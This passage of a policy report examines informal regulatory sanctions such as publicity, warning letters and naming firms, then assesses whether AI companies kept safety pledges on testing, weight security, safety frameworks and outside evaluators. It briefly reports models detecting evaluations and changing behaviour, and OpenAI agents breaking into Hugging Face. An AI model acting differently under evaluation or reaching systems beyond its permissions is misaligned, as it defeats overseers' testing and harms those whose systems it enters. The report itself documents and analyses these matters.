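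Customers may have added to the pressure. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after OSHA published its violations. A former head of OSHA said that company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the finding that publicity works when someone can penalise the employer for its conduct.

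AI safety pledges and climate targets mostly protect outsiders, who cannot strike or leave as workers can.

### Would publicity work without a fine?

Johnson's study shows that publicity can add to the effect of a fine, but not that it can replace one. Every company in an OSHA press release had also received a large fine, and the press release told other employers about it. Some of those employers may have improved because they feared the publicity, and others because they learned that OSHA was inspecting nearby workplaces and imposing heavy fines. The results for unions suggest that pressure from workers was important, but they don't rule out fear of fines.

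Research on pollution gives a reason for caution about relying on measures that carry no fine. Johnson's draft discusses a study by Shimshack and Ward (2005) of inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect on other companies.

Shimshack and Ward's result suggests that companies take notice of whether an offender is fined, and that a regulator should not expect other companies to respond simply because it has dealt with one offender. The result does not show that public criticism would fail, because other companies may never hear about an inspection that ends without a fine, whereas a warning can be published.

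Companies may also behave better when they remember enforcement against others. Johnson mentions a survey of 233 manufacturers by Thornton and colleagues (2005), in which companies that could recall more examples were more likely to say they had improved their own environmental performance. However, this may be because companies that already care about the environment follow enforcement news more closely.

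Armour and colleagues found reputational losses among companies in Britain that were also fined or ordered to pay compensation. They measured share prices, so their results don't show whether the companies behaved better afterwards.

### Evidence on broken promises

Few of these studies include broken promises. Liebman and Milhaupt sorted the exchanges' criticisms into six types of misconduct, such as misleading disclosure and late reports, and none is a failure to keep a public commitment. The closest type, profit forecasts that were wrong or that the company failed to correct in time, accounted for about 20% of the criticisms. But a forecast is a prediction, which a company can correct by publishing a new number, whereas an executive who promised to buy 150 million yuan of shares has to find the money to buy them.

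This difference could make criticism less effective when companies break promises. The state-owned companies that D'Acunto and colleagues studied could respond by giving fewer guarantees, and many employers in Johnson's study could fix a hazard for less than a large fine. Keeping a promise may cost a company far more than the damage to its reputation from breaking it.

Jiang and colleagues studied corporate emissions targets, which are promises, but in a setting with almost no sanctions. Investors and journalists reacted little when companies missed their targets, which suggests that they will not punish broken promises on their own initiative. The study does not show whether they would react if a regulator published a list of the companies that missed their targets.

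Wu's count of 509 supervisory measures is the closest thing to a sample of official warnings for broken commitments. It records how often officials acted, but not how many promisors then performed or paid compensation. Researchers could find out by following each case for a year or two after the measure. They would also need a comparison group, since some promisors would have performed late without a warning.

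Thresholds in exchange rules could provide that comparison, much as OSHA's cutoff did for Johnson. For example, one of the Shanghai exchange's thresholds for public condemnation is 20 million yuan in forbidden trades. A researcher could compare shareholders slightly above and slightly below that amount and see which of them broke another commitment.

The Shanghai threshold is public, so a shareholder can sell 19 million yuan of shares to stay below it. Those just under the threshold may be the most calculating offenders, which would bias the comparison. In the 2000s the Shenzhen exchange kept its thresholds for public criticism secret to prevent such manipulation. Its old case files could therefore be a better test, although they would mostly concern hidden loans and transactions rather than broken promises.

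## When is an informal sanction unfair or unlawful?

An informal sanction is unfair if it damages a company before the company can respond, or if nobody will correct it when it is wrong. It can be unlawful, for example, if a regulator breaks its own rules on publicity or, in the United States, if an official uses threats to suppress speech. Mistakes matter because published criticism can lower a company's share price even without a fine.

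Hearings and appeals reduce the risk of mistakes, but they take time, and speed is one of the main reasons to use an informal sanction. An authority therefore has to decide which protections a company needs before publication and which can wait until afterwards.

### Naming firms under investigation

In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating. Under a policy that had barely changed since 2001, it announced an investigation only in exceptional circumstances. It proposed to decide instead based on whether an announcement would serve the public interest. Firms would get 24 hours' notice, according to Jones (2025), in *House of Lords committee tells FCA not to proceed*.

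The FCA argued that customers could protect themselves sooner, witnesses might come forward, and other firms would learn which conduct to avoid. Consumer groups agreed, and the Financial Inclusion Centre's *FIC submission to CP24/2* (2024) called for much greater transparency.

The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) reports that most firms objected to the plan to publicise investigations because an investigation comes before any finding of wrongdoing. They expected the public to presume guilt, and many pointed out that about 65% of the FCA's enforcement cases ended without action. They also warned that a small firm might lose its customers or funding and collapse before the FCA cleared it. TheCityUK's *Our response to FCA CP24/2* also calls the plan disproportionate and out of line with other leading financial centres.

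The FCA replied that announcing regulatory action often had no effect on a firm's share price. Prices typically moved when the announcement gave details of a possible cost, such as a large compensation bill. This does not address the concern about small firms, many of which have no share price.

The FCA also said in June 2025 that none of the investigations into regulated firms it had opened since April 2023 had closed without action. This is weak evidence, because those investigations were at most 26 months old, and the average investigation had lasted 42 months in 2023/24. The FCA might still have dropped some of them later.

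In November 2024 the FCA offered firms ten business days' notice of an announcement, plus two more days if it then decided to go ahead, and promised to consider how the announcement would affect the firm. A House of Lords committee was still not convinced (UK Parliament, *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way*, 2025), and the FCA abandoned the public interest test in March 2025.

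The FCA's new policy, in force since June 2025, keeps the exceptional circumstances test for regulated firms. But the FCA can now name businesses it suspects of operating without authorisation, confirm an investigation that the firm or a public body has already revealed, and describe an investigation without naming the firm.

The FCA opened 33 enforcement operations between 3 June 2025 and 30 April 2026. It named the subject of five and announced two anonymously, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA letter to Financial Services Regulation Committee on lessons learned* (2026). The two anonymous cases involve home and travel insurers, and the FCA said it might have named them under the public interest test. Customers therefore know that the FCA is investigating an insurer in these markets, but not whether it is their own.

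### The first court test of the FCA's policy

The Claims Protection Agency, which signed customers up for car finance compensation claims, went to court to stop the FCA from naming it. Legal Futures' *FCA goes public with claims company investigation after court battle* reports that the FCA was investigating what the firm had told customers about their likely compensation and whether it had pressured them to sign up.

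FCA staff had first recommended an anonymous announcement, because the suspected conduct was widespread among such firms and naming this one could harm it. The official in charge asked them to consider other points, including the benefit to the firm's customers. In a second memo, staff recommended naming the firm so that customers could withdraw instead of paying it 30% of a much smaller sum than they had expected.

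The High Court upheld the decision, as Medvinskaia, Samuels and Sheridan (2026) explain in *R (Claims Protection Agency Limited) v. The Financial Conduct Authority*. The judge held that the case must be exceptional compared with other investigations, since every investigation involves serious concerns. The FCA must also have a reason to name the firm beyond its reasons for announcing the investigation. The judge accepted that some of the FCA's reasoning could be called weak, but its wish to alert this firm's customers was enough.

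The FCA gave the firm only 24 hours' notice but agreed to delay the announcement until the court had ruled, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FCA naming and shaming gets real*. The court then kept the firm anonymous until it had no appeals left. This protected the firm but disadvantaged its customers, who could not learn its name from the court's judgment until 2 January 2026, although the FCA had told the firm on 12 August 2025 that it would be named.

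A company has less reason to object when a regulator criticises it for a broken commitment, because the regulator has usually already found a breach. Anyone could see that Zhang Yaokun had bought too few shares. But outsiders may not know why a promise failed. An executive whose lender collapsed would want to explain this before the CSRC published a warning letter, but the CSRC's rules do not require it to give her that chance.

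### The American recommendation of 1973

American officials recognised the dangers of publicity much earlier. Gellhorn (1973) argued in *Adverse Agency Publicity* that agencies were using publicity to punish people without clear standards or safeguards. He wrote the report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

ACUS's *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973) recommended that every agency publish rules for its publicity. Announcements should be factual and avoid disparaging language. If an agency relies on unproven allegations, it should say so prominently. Where practicable, it should give the company advance notice and time to prepare a response.

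ACUS accepted that an agency may need to warn the public immediately about a significant risk to health or safety, or of substantial economic harm. But if the company can remove the danger by stopping what it is doing, the agency should, where feasible, let it do so instead of publicising the case.

If an announcement turns out to be wrong or misleading and the person it names asks for a correction, ACUS says the agency should publish one in the same way as the original. For example, an agency that issued a press release should issue another rather than add a note to an old web page. CPSC, the US consumer product regulator, told ACUS that it already had to publish retractions in a similar way to the original.

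### Warnings that courts will not review

ACUS also observed that courts almost never effectively reviewed agencies' publicity. Companies still struggle to challenge FDA warning letters, as a group of ear candle makers found. Ear candles are hollow tubes of waxed fabric that users light at one end after putting the other in an ear.

In February 2010 the FDA sent warning letters to 15 makers and distributors of ear candles. It considered the candles unapproved medical devices because the companies sold them as treatments for problems such as ear infections. It had also received reports of burns and ruptured eardrums. Several of the companies sued, arguing that the letters effectively outlawed their products.

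They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to review "final agency action". To be final, an action must complete the agency's decision-making and either determine someone's rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Judge Garland held in *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012) that the letters met neither condition.

The FDA had not finished deciding, because it had invited the companies to send more information and said it would evaluate what they sent. The letters also imposed no obligation. They asked the companies to stop selling the candles but did not order them to, and they did not commit the FDA to further action.

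The companies feared having to defend themselves in an enforcement case later, but Garland held that practical consequences of this kind do not make a letter final. By this reasoning, losing customers because of a warning letter would not make it easier for a company to challenge the letter. Yet the FDA publishes its warning letters online, and they often cause significant financial harm, according to *Can a Citizen Petition Denial Turn a Warning Letter Into Final Agency Action?* (Dickos, 2026).

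A company that disagrees with an FDA warning letter can send the agency evidence and ask it to reconsider. Duane Morris' *DC Circuit Determines That FDA Warning Letters Are Not Final Agency Action* (2012) recommends replying promptly, because the reply gives a court something to evaluate if the FDA later takes enforcement action. The company can also ignore the letter and argue its case if the FDA tries to seize its products, stop its sales or fine it, but this is risky.

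Companies may now have another way to challenge a letter in court, starting with a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to withdraw the letter. The drug company Hybrid Pharma petitioned over letters from 2018 and 2022, and the FDA refused. In January 2026 a federal court in Florida allowed the company to challenge the letters themselves, which Dickos describes as a first.

This route is slow, and Hybrid Pharma had to sue just to get an answer to its petition. The court decided only that the case could proceed, not that the letters were wrong, and other courts do not have to follow its ruling.

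The wording of a letter also affects whether a court will review it. Yeary (2019) describes a case where the court that decided *Holistic Candlers* agreed to review letters from CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes. The letters told a drug company that it must change how it calculated its rebates. Yeary thought the court's reasoning might also apply to FDA warning letters. If it does not, an agency can avoid review by making its letters sound tentative, even though publishing them may do just as much damage.

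### When persuasion becomes coercion

American courts are more willing to step in when an official uses informal pressure to suppress speech, which the First Amendment protects. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to identify books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission sent lists of these to a wholesale distributor, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. Police officers then visited him to ask what he had done in response.

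The distributor stopped supplying the publications, and several publishers sued. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, since it had no power to punish anyone. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people do not lightly ignore officials who hint at prosecution. It also objected that publishers got no hearing before the commission listed their books and no court review afterwards. But it said officials could still contact people informally to help them obey a valid law and avoid prosecution.

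The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, had sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's financial regulator. It claimed that, in a private meeting in 2018, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in Lloyd's violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

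The Court unanimously held that, if these claims were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. She was free to criticise the NRA and urge others to cut ties with it, and she could punish insurers for breaking insurance law. But she could not use the threat of that punishment to make insurers help her suppress the NRA's views. The case was at an early stage, so the Court did not decide whether the claims were true.

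To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's wording and tone, whether she had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took her message as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing. No single factor is decisive. An official with regulatory power therefore has to be more careful than one without it, even if they use the same words.

By these standards, a regulator that asks a company to explain a broken promise is normally using persuasion, even if the request is public and embarrassing. The regulator can also warn that it will enforce a law the company has broken. The risk of coercion is greater if no law required the promise, because the regulator may be tempted to threaten the company over something unrelated.

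Suppose a social media company promises to remove certain lawful posts and then stops removing them. If an official threatens it with a competition investigation unless it resumes, the official is using an unrelated power to suppress speech. The company's promise probably would not excuse the threat, because the official would still be trying to control what people can read.

The same threat over a promise to buy shares would raise few First Amendment problems, because buying shares is not normally speech. It could still be an abuse of power if the official had no genuine reason to investigate. AI safety pledges can raise either issue. Pressing a developer to protect its model from theft mainly concerns conduct, but pressing it to stop its chatbot from expressing certain political opinions is much closer to what the officials did in these two cases.

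In both cases the officials pressured a go-between. The distributor and the insurers had less reason to resist than the publishers and the NRA, whose speech was at stake. A regulator that wants a company to keep a promise should therefore approach the company itself, not its bank or suppliers.

### Five safeguards

The disputes over publicity, review and coercion suggest five safeguards. The table shows how a regulator could apply them before publishing a warning to an executive who promised to buy shares and bought none.

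| Safeguard | What the regulator should do | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Stated legal basis | Name the rule she broke and the power to issue the warning, or say that no rule required her to keep the promise | Threats that the regulator has no power to carry out |
| Notice | Send her the draft and give her time to respond | Factual mistakes and harm before she can answer |
| Published reply | Publish her explanation alongside the warning | A one-sided account |
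| Correction | Correct any mistake as prominently as it published the warning | Damage from claims that the regulator knows are wrong |
| Appeal | Let a court or another independent body cancel the warning | Mistakes that the regulator will not admit |

Giving a company notice before criticising it has the clearest drawback, because it delays information that other people may need. A regulator can usually wait ten business days to criticise a missed deadline for buying shares, since the deadline has already passed. But if a broken promise puts people in danger, the regulator may have to publish the basic facts at once and add the company's reply later.

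An appeal protects a company's reputation best if the regulator waits for the result before publishing, as the FCA did in the Claims Protection Agency case. But if every appeal delayed publication, companies could appeal just to delay a warning. A court could limit this by delaying publication only when the company shows that the warning is probably wrong.

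## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept it?

AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish what they learn and, since September 2026, let outsiders in to check. They have kept some of these pledges and missed or weakened others, but many are too vague for an outsider to tell whether they have been kept. No regulator is known to have sanctioned a company over any of the four disputed pledges described below.

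### What the early pledges made checkable

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

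The companies' commitments to the White House did not cover smaller, cheaper models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then released. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments, and only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a report on its new model, but not whether it had limited access to the model's weights, unless the company chose to describe its security.

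At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. The group included many of the White House signatories, Elon Musk's xAI, and developers from Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for severe risks and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

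Part of this promise is easy to check, because companies had to publish a framework by February 2025. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework later. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details.

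A company can run every test it promised and still get a misleading result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Outsiders therefore cannot establish that a model is safe just by confirming that the company ran the tests.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the promise to secure model weights into three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Assessing 16 companies on every indicator required 480 judgements.

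The researchers searched each company's published documents up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the initial disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

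The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The table shows the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
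| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% |

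The study's abstract gives 17% for model weights, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scores 100% in one chart and zero in the text. The lower figure fits the study's statements that 11 companies scored zero and that none got full marks. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0%, and the next eight averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices matched the commitments more closely. If so, high scores may partly reflect what companies would have done without signing. The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show how much the companies changed.

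### Why a low score does not prove a breach

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so their results don't distinguish a broken promise from one that was kept but not disclosed. A company that protected its model weights well but never described how scored zero on security, the same as a company that left them unprotected. A zero could also mean that the promise made little sense for the company, because the White House asked all the signatories to secure their weights, including some that mostly do not develop models.

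Some companies may have kept quiet for good reason, since details of their security could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators for securing weights by publishing something about its practices, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

The scores can also be too high. The high average for marking AI-generated content includes companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that do make them averaged a lower 83.9%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

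The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which the researchers found public evidence, and the share of promises that companies kept could be higher or lower. The study is stronger evidence about the commitments' design, because after more than a year, and after reviewing hundreds of documents, the researchers often could not tell whether the companies had done what they promised the White House.

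A company's claim to have kept a commitment was not always enough to show that it had. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, but Wang and colleagues gave credit on that commitment only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

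Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments:

- state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it
- fit each company's role, for example by asking only model developers to secure model weights
- let the public verify them, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did about each promise.

Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page would make lapses easier to notice, as the FDA's database does for studies that drug companies have promised, but Anthropic writes and judges the entries itself.

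Later assessments have mostly examined AI companies' safety practices rather than whether they kept particular promises. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, including American courts' use of sentencing software and the EU's AI Act, and describes voluntary commitments by leading AI developers as the weakest institutional design of the six. This is one analyst's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that others could rate some of the arrangements differently.

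### Google and the missing model card

On 25 March 2025, Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Developers usually use this document to report a model's abilities and safety tests. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a more detailed one at the end of April.

That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for publishing its safety reports.

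Google had said in April that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. In reply to the letter, it said that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

This pledge is best classed as contested. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so a report published weeks after a model's release doesn't clearly break them. The parliamentarians still had a good point, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model. The 2023 White House commitments are a firmer basis for criticism, since Google promised in them to report on its significant new public releases, and a release labelled experimental is still public.

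The letter resembles a regulator's public criticism, but the parliamentarians signed it as individuals and had no power to follow it with anything harsher. No regulator publicly took up their complaint.

### OpenAI and 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems under human control when they are much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

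The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it close to the promised 20%.

Five US senators wrote to OpenAI that summer to ask whether it would honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. This is a looser promise than the original, which was about controlling superintelligent systems, because company-wide safety work could include stopping current chatbots from giving dangerous advice.

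Whether OpenAI kept the pledge is disputed, and outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing how much computing power the company had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used for safety, and which work it counts as safety work. OpenAI's reply to the senators included none of this information.

The wording also favours OpenAI in two ways. The four years do not end until July 2027, so the company could still claim to be on schedule. And it promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, which is probably a small part of what it has now. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise as worded while using far less than 20% of its current computing power for safety.

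No regulator is known to have acted on the pledge. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the suit to incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its systems. In the best-known incident, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened. The draft covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months.

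The May deadline passed without a new framework or a public explanation from xAI. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, drew attention to the failure. xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

xAI broke this pledge and then performed it late. For those three months it looked like a lapsed promise. Of the four cases this is the easiest to judge, and the only reason is that xAI had named a document and a date. An official with the power to send a warning letter could have written one in May 2025 from two public facts, much as the CSRC's Jiangsu office could find a breach from Zhang Yaokun's share purchases. No regulator is known to have done so.

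### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally contained one of the strongest promises in the industry. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities.

Anthropic removed that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

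Anthropic revised this pledge, announced the change and gave a reason. It is not known to have reached the point where the old policy would have required it to pause. The old policy had also always allowed amendments.

Critics can fairly object that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as it came to have more to lose. Its argument about careless rivals may be right, but the same argument would have applied when the company made the promise and took credit for it.

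Anthropic didn't need approval from anyone outside the company to change its pledge. A Chinese listed company normally needs its shareholders' approval to change a commitment, and a British bidder needs the Takeover Panel's approval to change an undertaking. The people who relied on Anthropic's pledge, such as employees who joined because of it, had no vote on the change, nor did the public it was meant to protect. No regulator is known to have responded.

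The new policy makes some of Anthropic's conduct easier to check. It relies on published plans and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Anthropic thus replaced a strong promise that nobody had yet been able to test with weaker ones that outsiders can examine.

### Embedding outside evaluators

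In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company let a team of outside evaluators work inside it, check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. His pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), promises "ongoing, employee-like access" and commits Anthropic to it immediately, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

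This could solve much of the problem that Wang and colleagues ran into. An evaluator inside a company can see whether the company protects its weights or runs the tests it promised, and can report the answer without publishing details that would help a thief.

Anthropic began about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

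METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI differ considerably in their terms, as the table shows. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and ITPro.

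| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, some of them unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
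| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Public reports; Apollo can also explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic has so far kept its pledge in substance, although the account of METR's terms comes from Anthropic. Its other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to do so. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

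OpenAI's pledge is contested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said employees often point out things that evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

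In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He adds that OpenAI linked the pilot to its promises under the later White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. To him this looks like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards full access.

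On the evidence so far, Mowshowitz is right about the gap, because someone who could talk freely only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would not have an employee's access. But Altman is not known to have set a deadline, so OpenAI can describe any shortfall as a first phase.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Access is of little use if evaluators are afraid to report what they find. Amodei compared his proposal to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

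Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw.

Gyges raised the objection a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which answer part of it. METR can publicly question redactions, so Anthropic would find it hard to suppress a finding unnoticed. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. But it still chooses its own evaluators, and the same few organisations work for several companies. METR, for example, is also carrying out two of the assessments at OpenAI.

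Ending an evaluator's access would also be visible, and the company would have to explain it. That gives evaluators some protection, but only if people outside the company care enough to object.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

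- internal controls that monitor models for dangers, such as help with weapons or unauthorised access to computer systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes any problems
- an audit by an independent outside body
- a review by the company's board of directors.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. On the day of the signing, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement.

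The accord covers less than the 2023 commitments, but its terms are easier to verify. An outsider can more easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "empowered" its safety team, as the 2023 signatories promised. However, the accord as signed still lacked dates.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. Gold (2026) reported in mid-October, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December its members met the signatories of the AI accord and agreed on the first deadlines. Reuters lists these in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, citing a White House statement.

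| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

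The last item is worded more weakly than the other three. A company whose committee meets in March could say it had aimed for January. But a company could also meet the auditor deadline by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow task. Nobody has yet published a standard for how independent the auditor must be or how much access it must have.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded evaluators to the accord, so they may already consider the auditor hired. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI's pilot satisfies the accord even though it falls short of Altman's pledge. A company that makes overlapping promises can draw attention to the easiest one it has kept.

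The accord does not yet meet Rost's test of accountability, which requires that someone can observe the company's conduct, that a competent body can make the company justify it, and that the body can impose consequences. An auditor could observe the conduct, and the task force could perhaps make the company justify it. But the White House has announced no consequence for missing a deadline, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

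## What can US authorities do about a broken AI safety pledge?

No federal law specifically requires an AI developer to keep a safety pledge, so federal officials usually have to show that the broken pledge deceived someone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would look for misled customers, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, would look for misled investors. California has a more direct rule in SB 53, a state law that has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish since January 2026.

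Suppose a developer promises to publish its safety test results whenever it releases a model, then releases a new one without publishing them. The table shows how each authority could respond.

| Route | Who acts | What they must prove | Possible steps before a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | The FTC | The promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | Warning letter, demand for information, settlement order |
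| Securities law | The SEC, or investors in court | The company misled investors about something important to them, in some cases knowingly or recklessly | Comment letter |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A large developer released a new model without the report the law requires | None set out in the law |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Much the same as in California | Questions from a new state office |
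| State consumer protection laws | State attorneys general | Much the same as for the FTC | Written assurance that the company will stop |
| Agreements with OpenAI | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI broke a term of its agreement | Questions to OpenAI |

### Deception under the FTC Act

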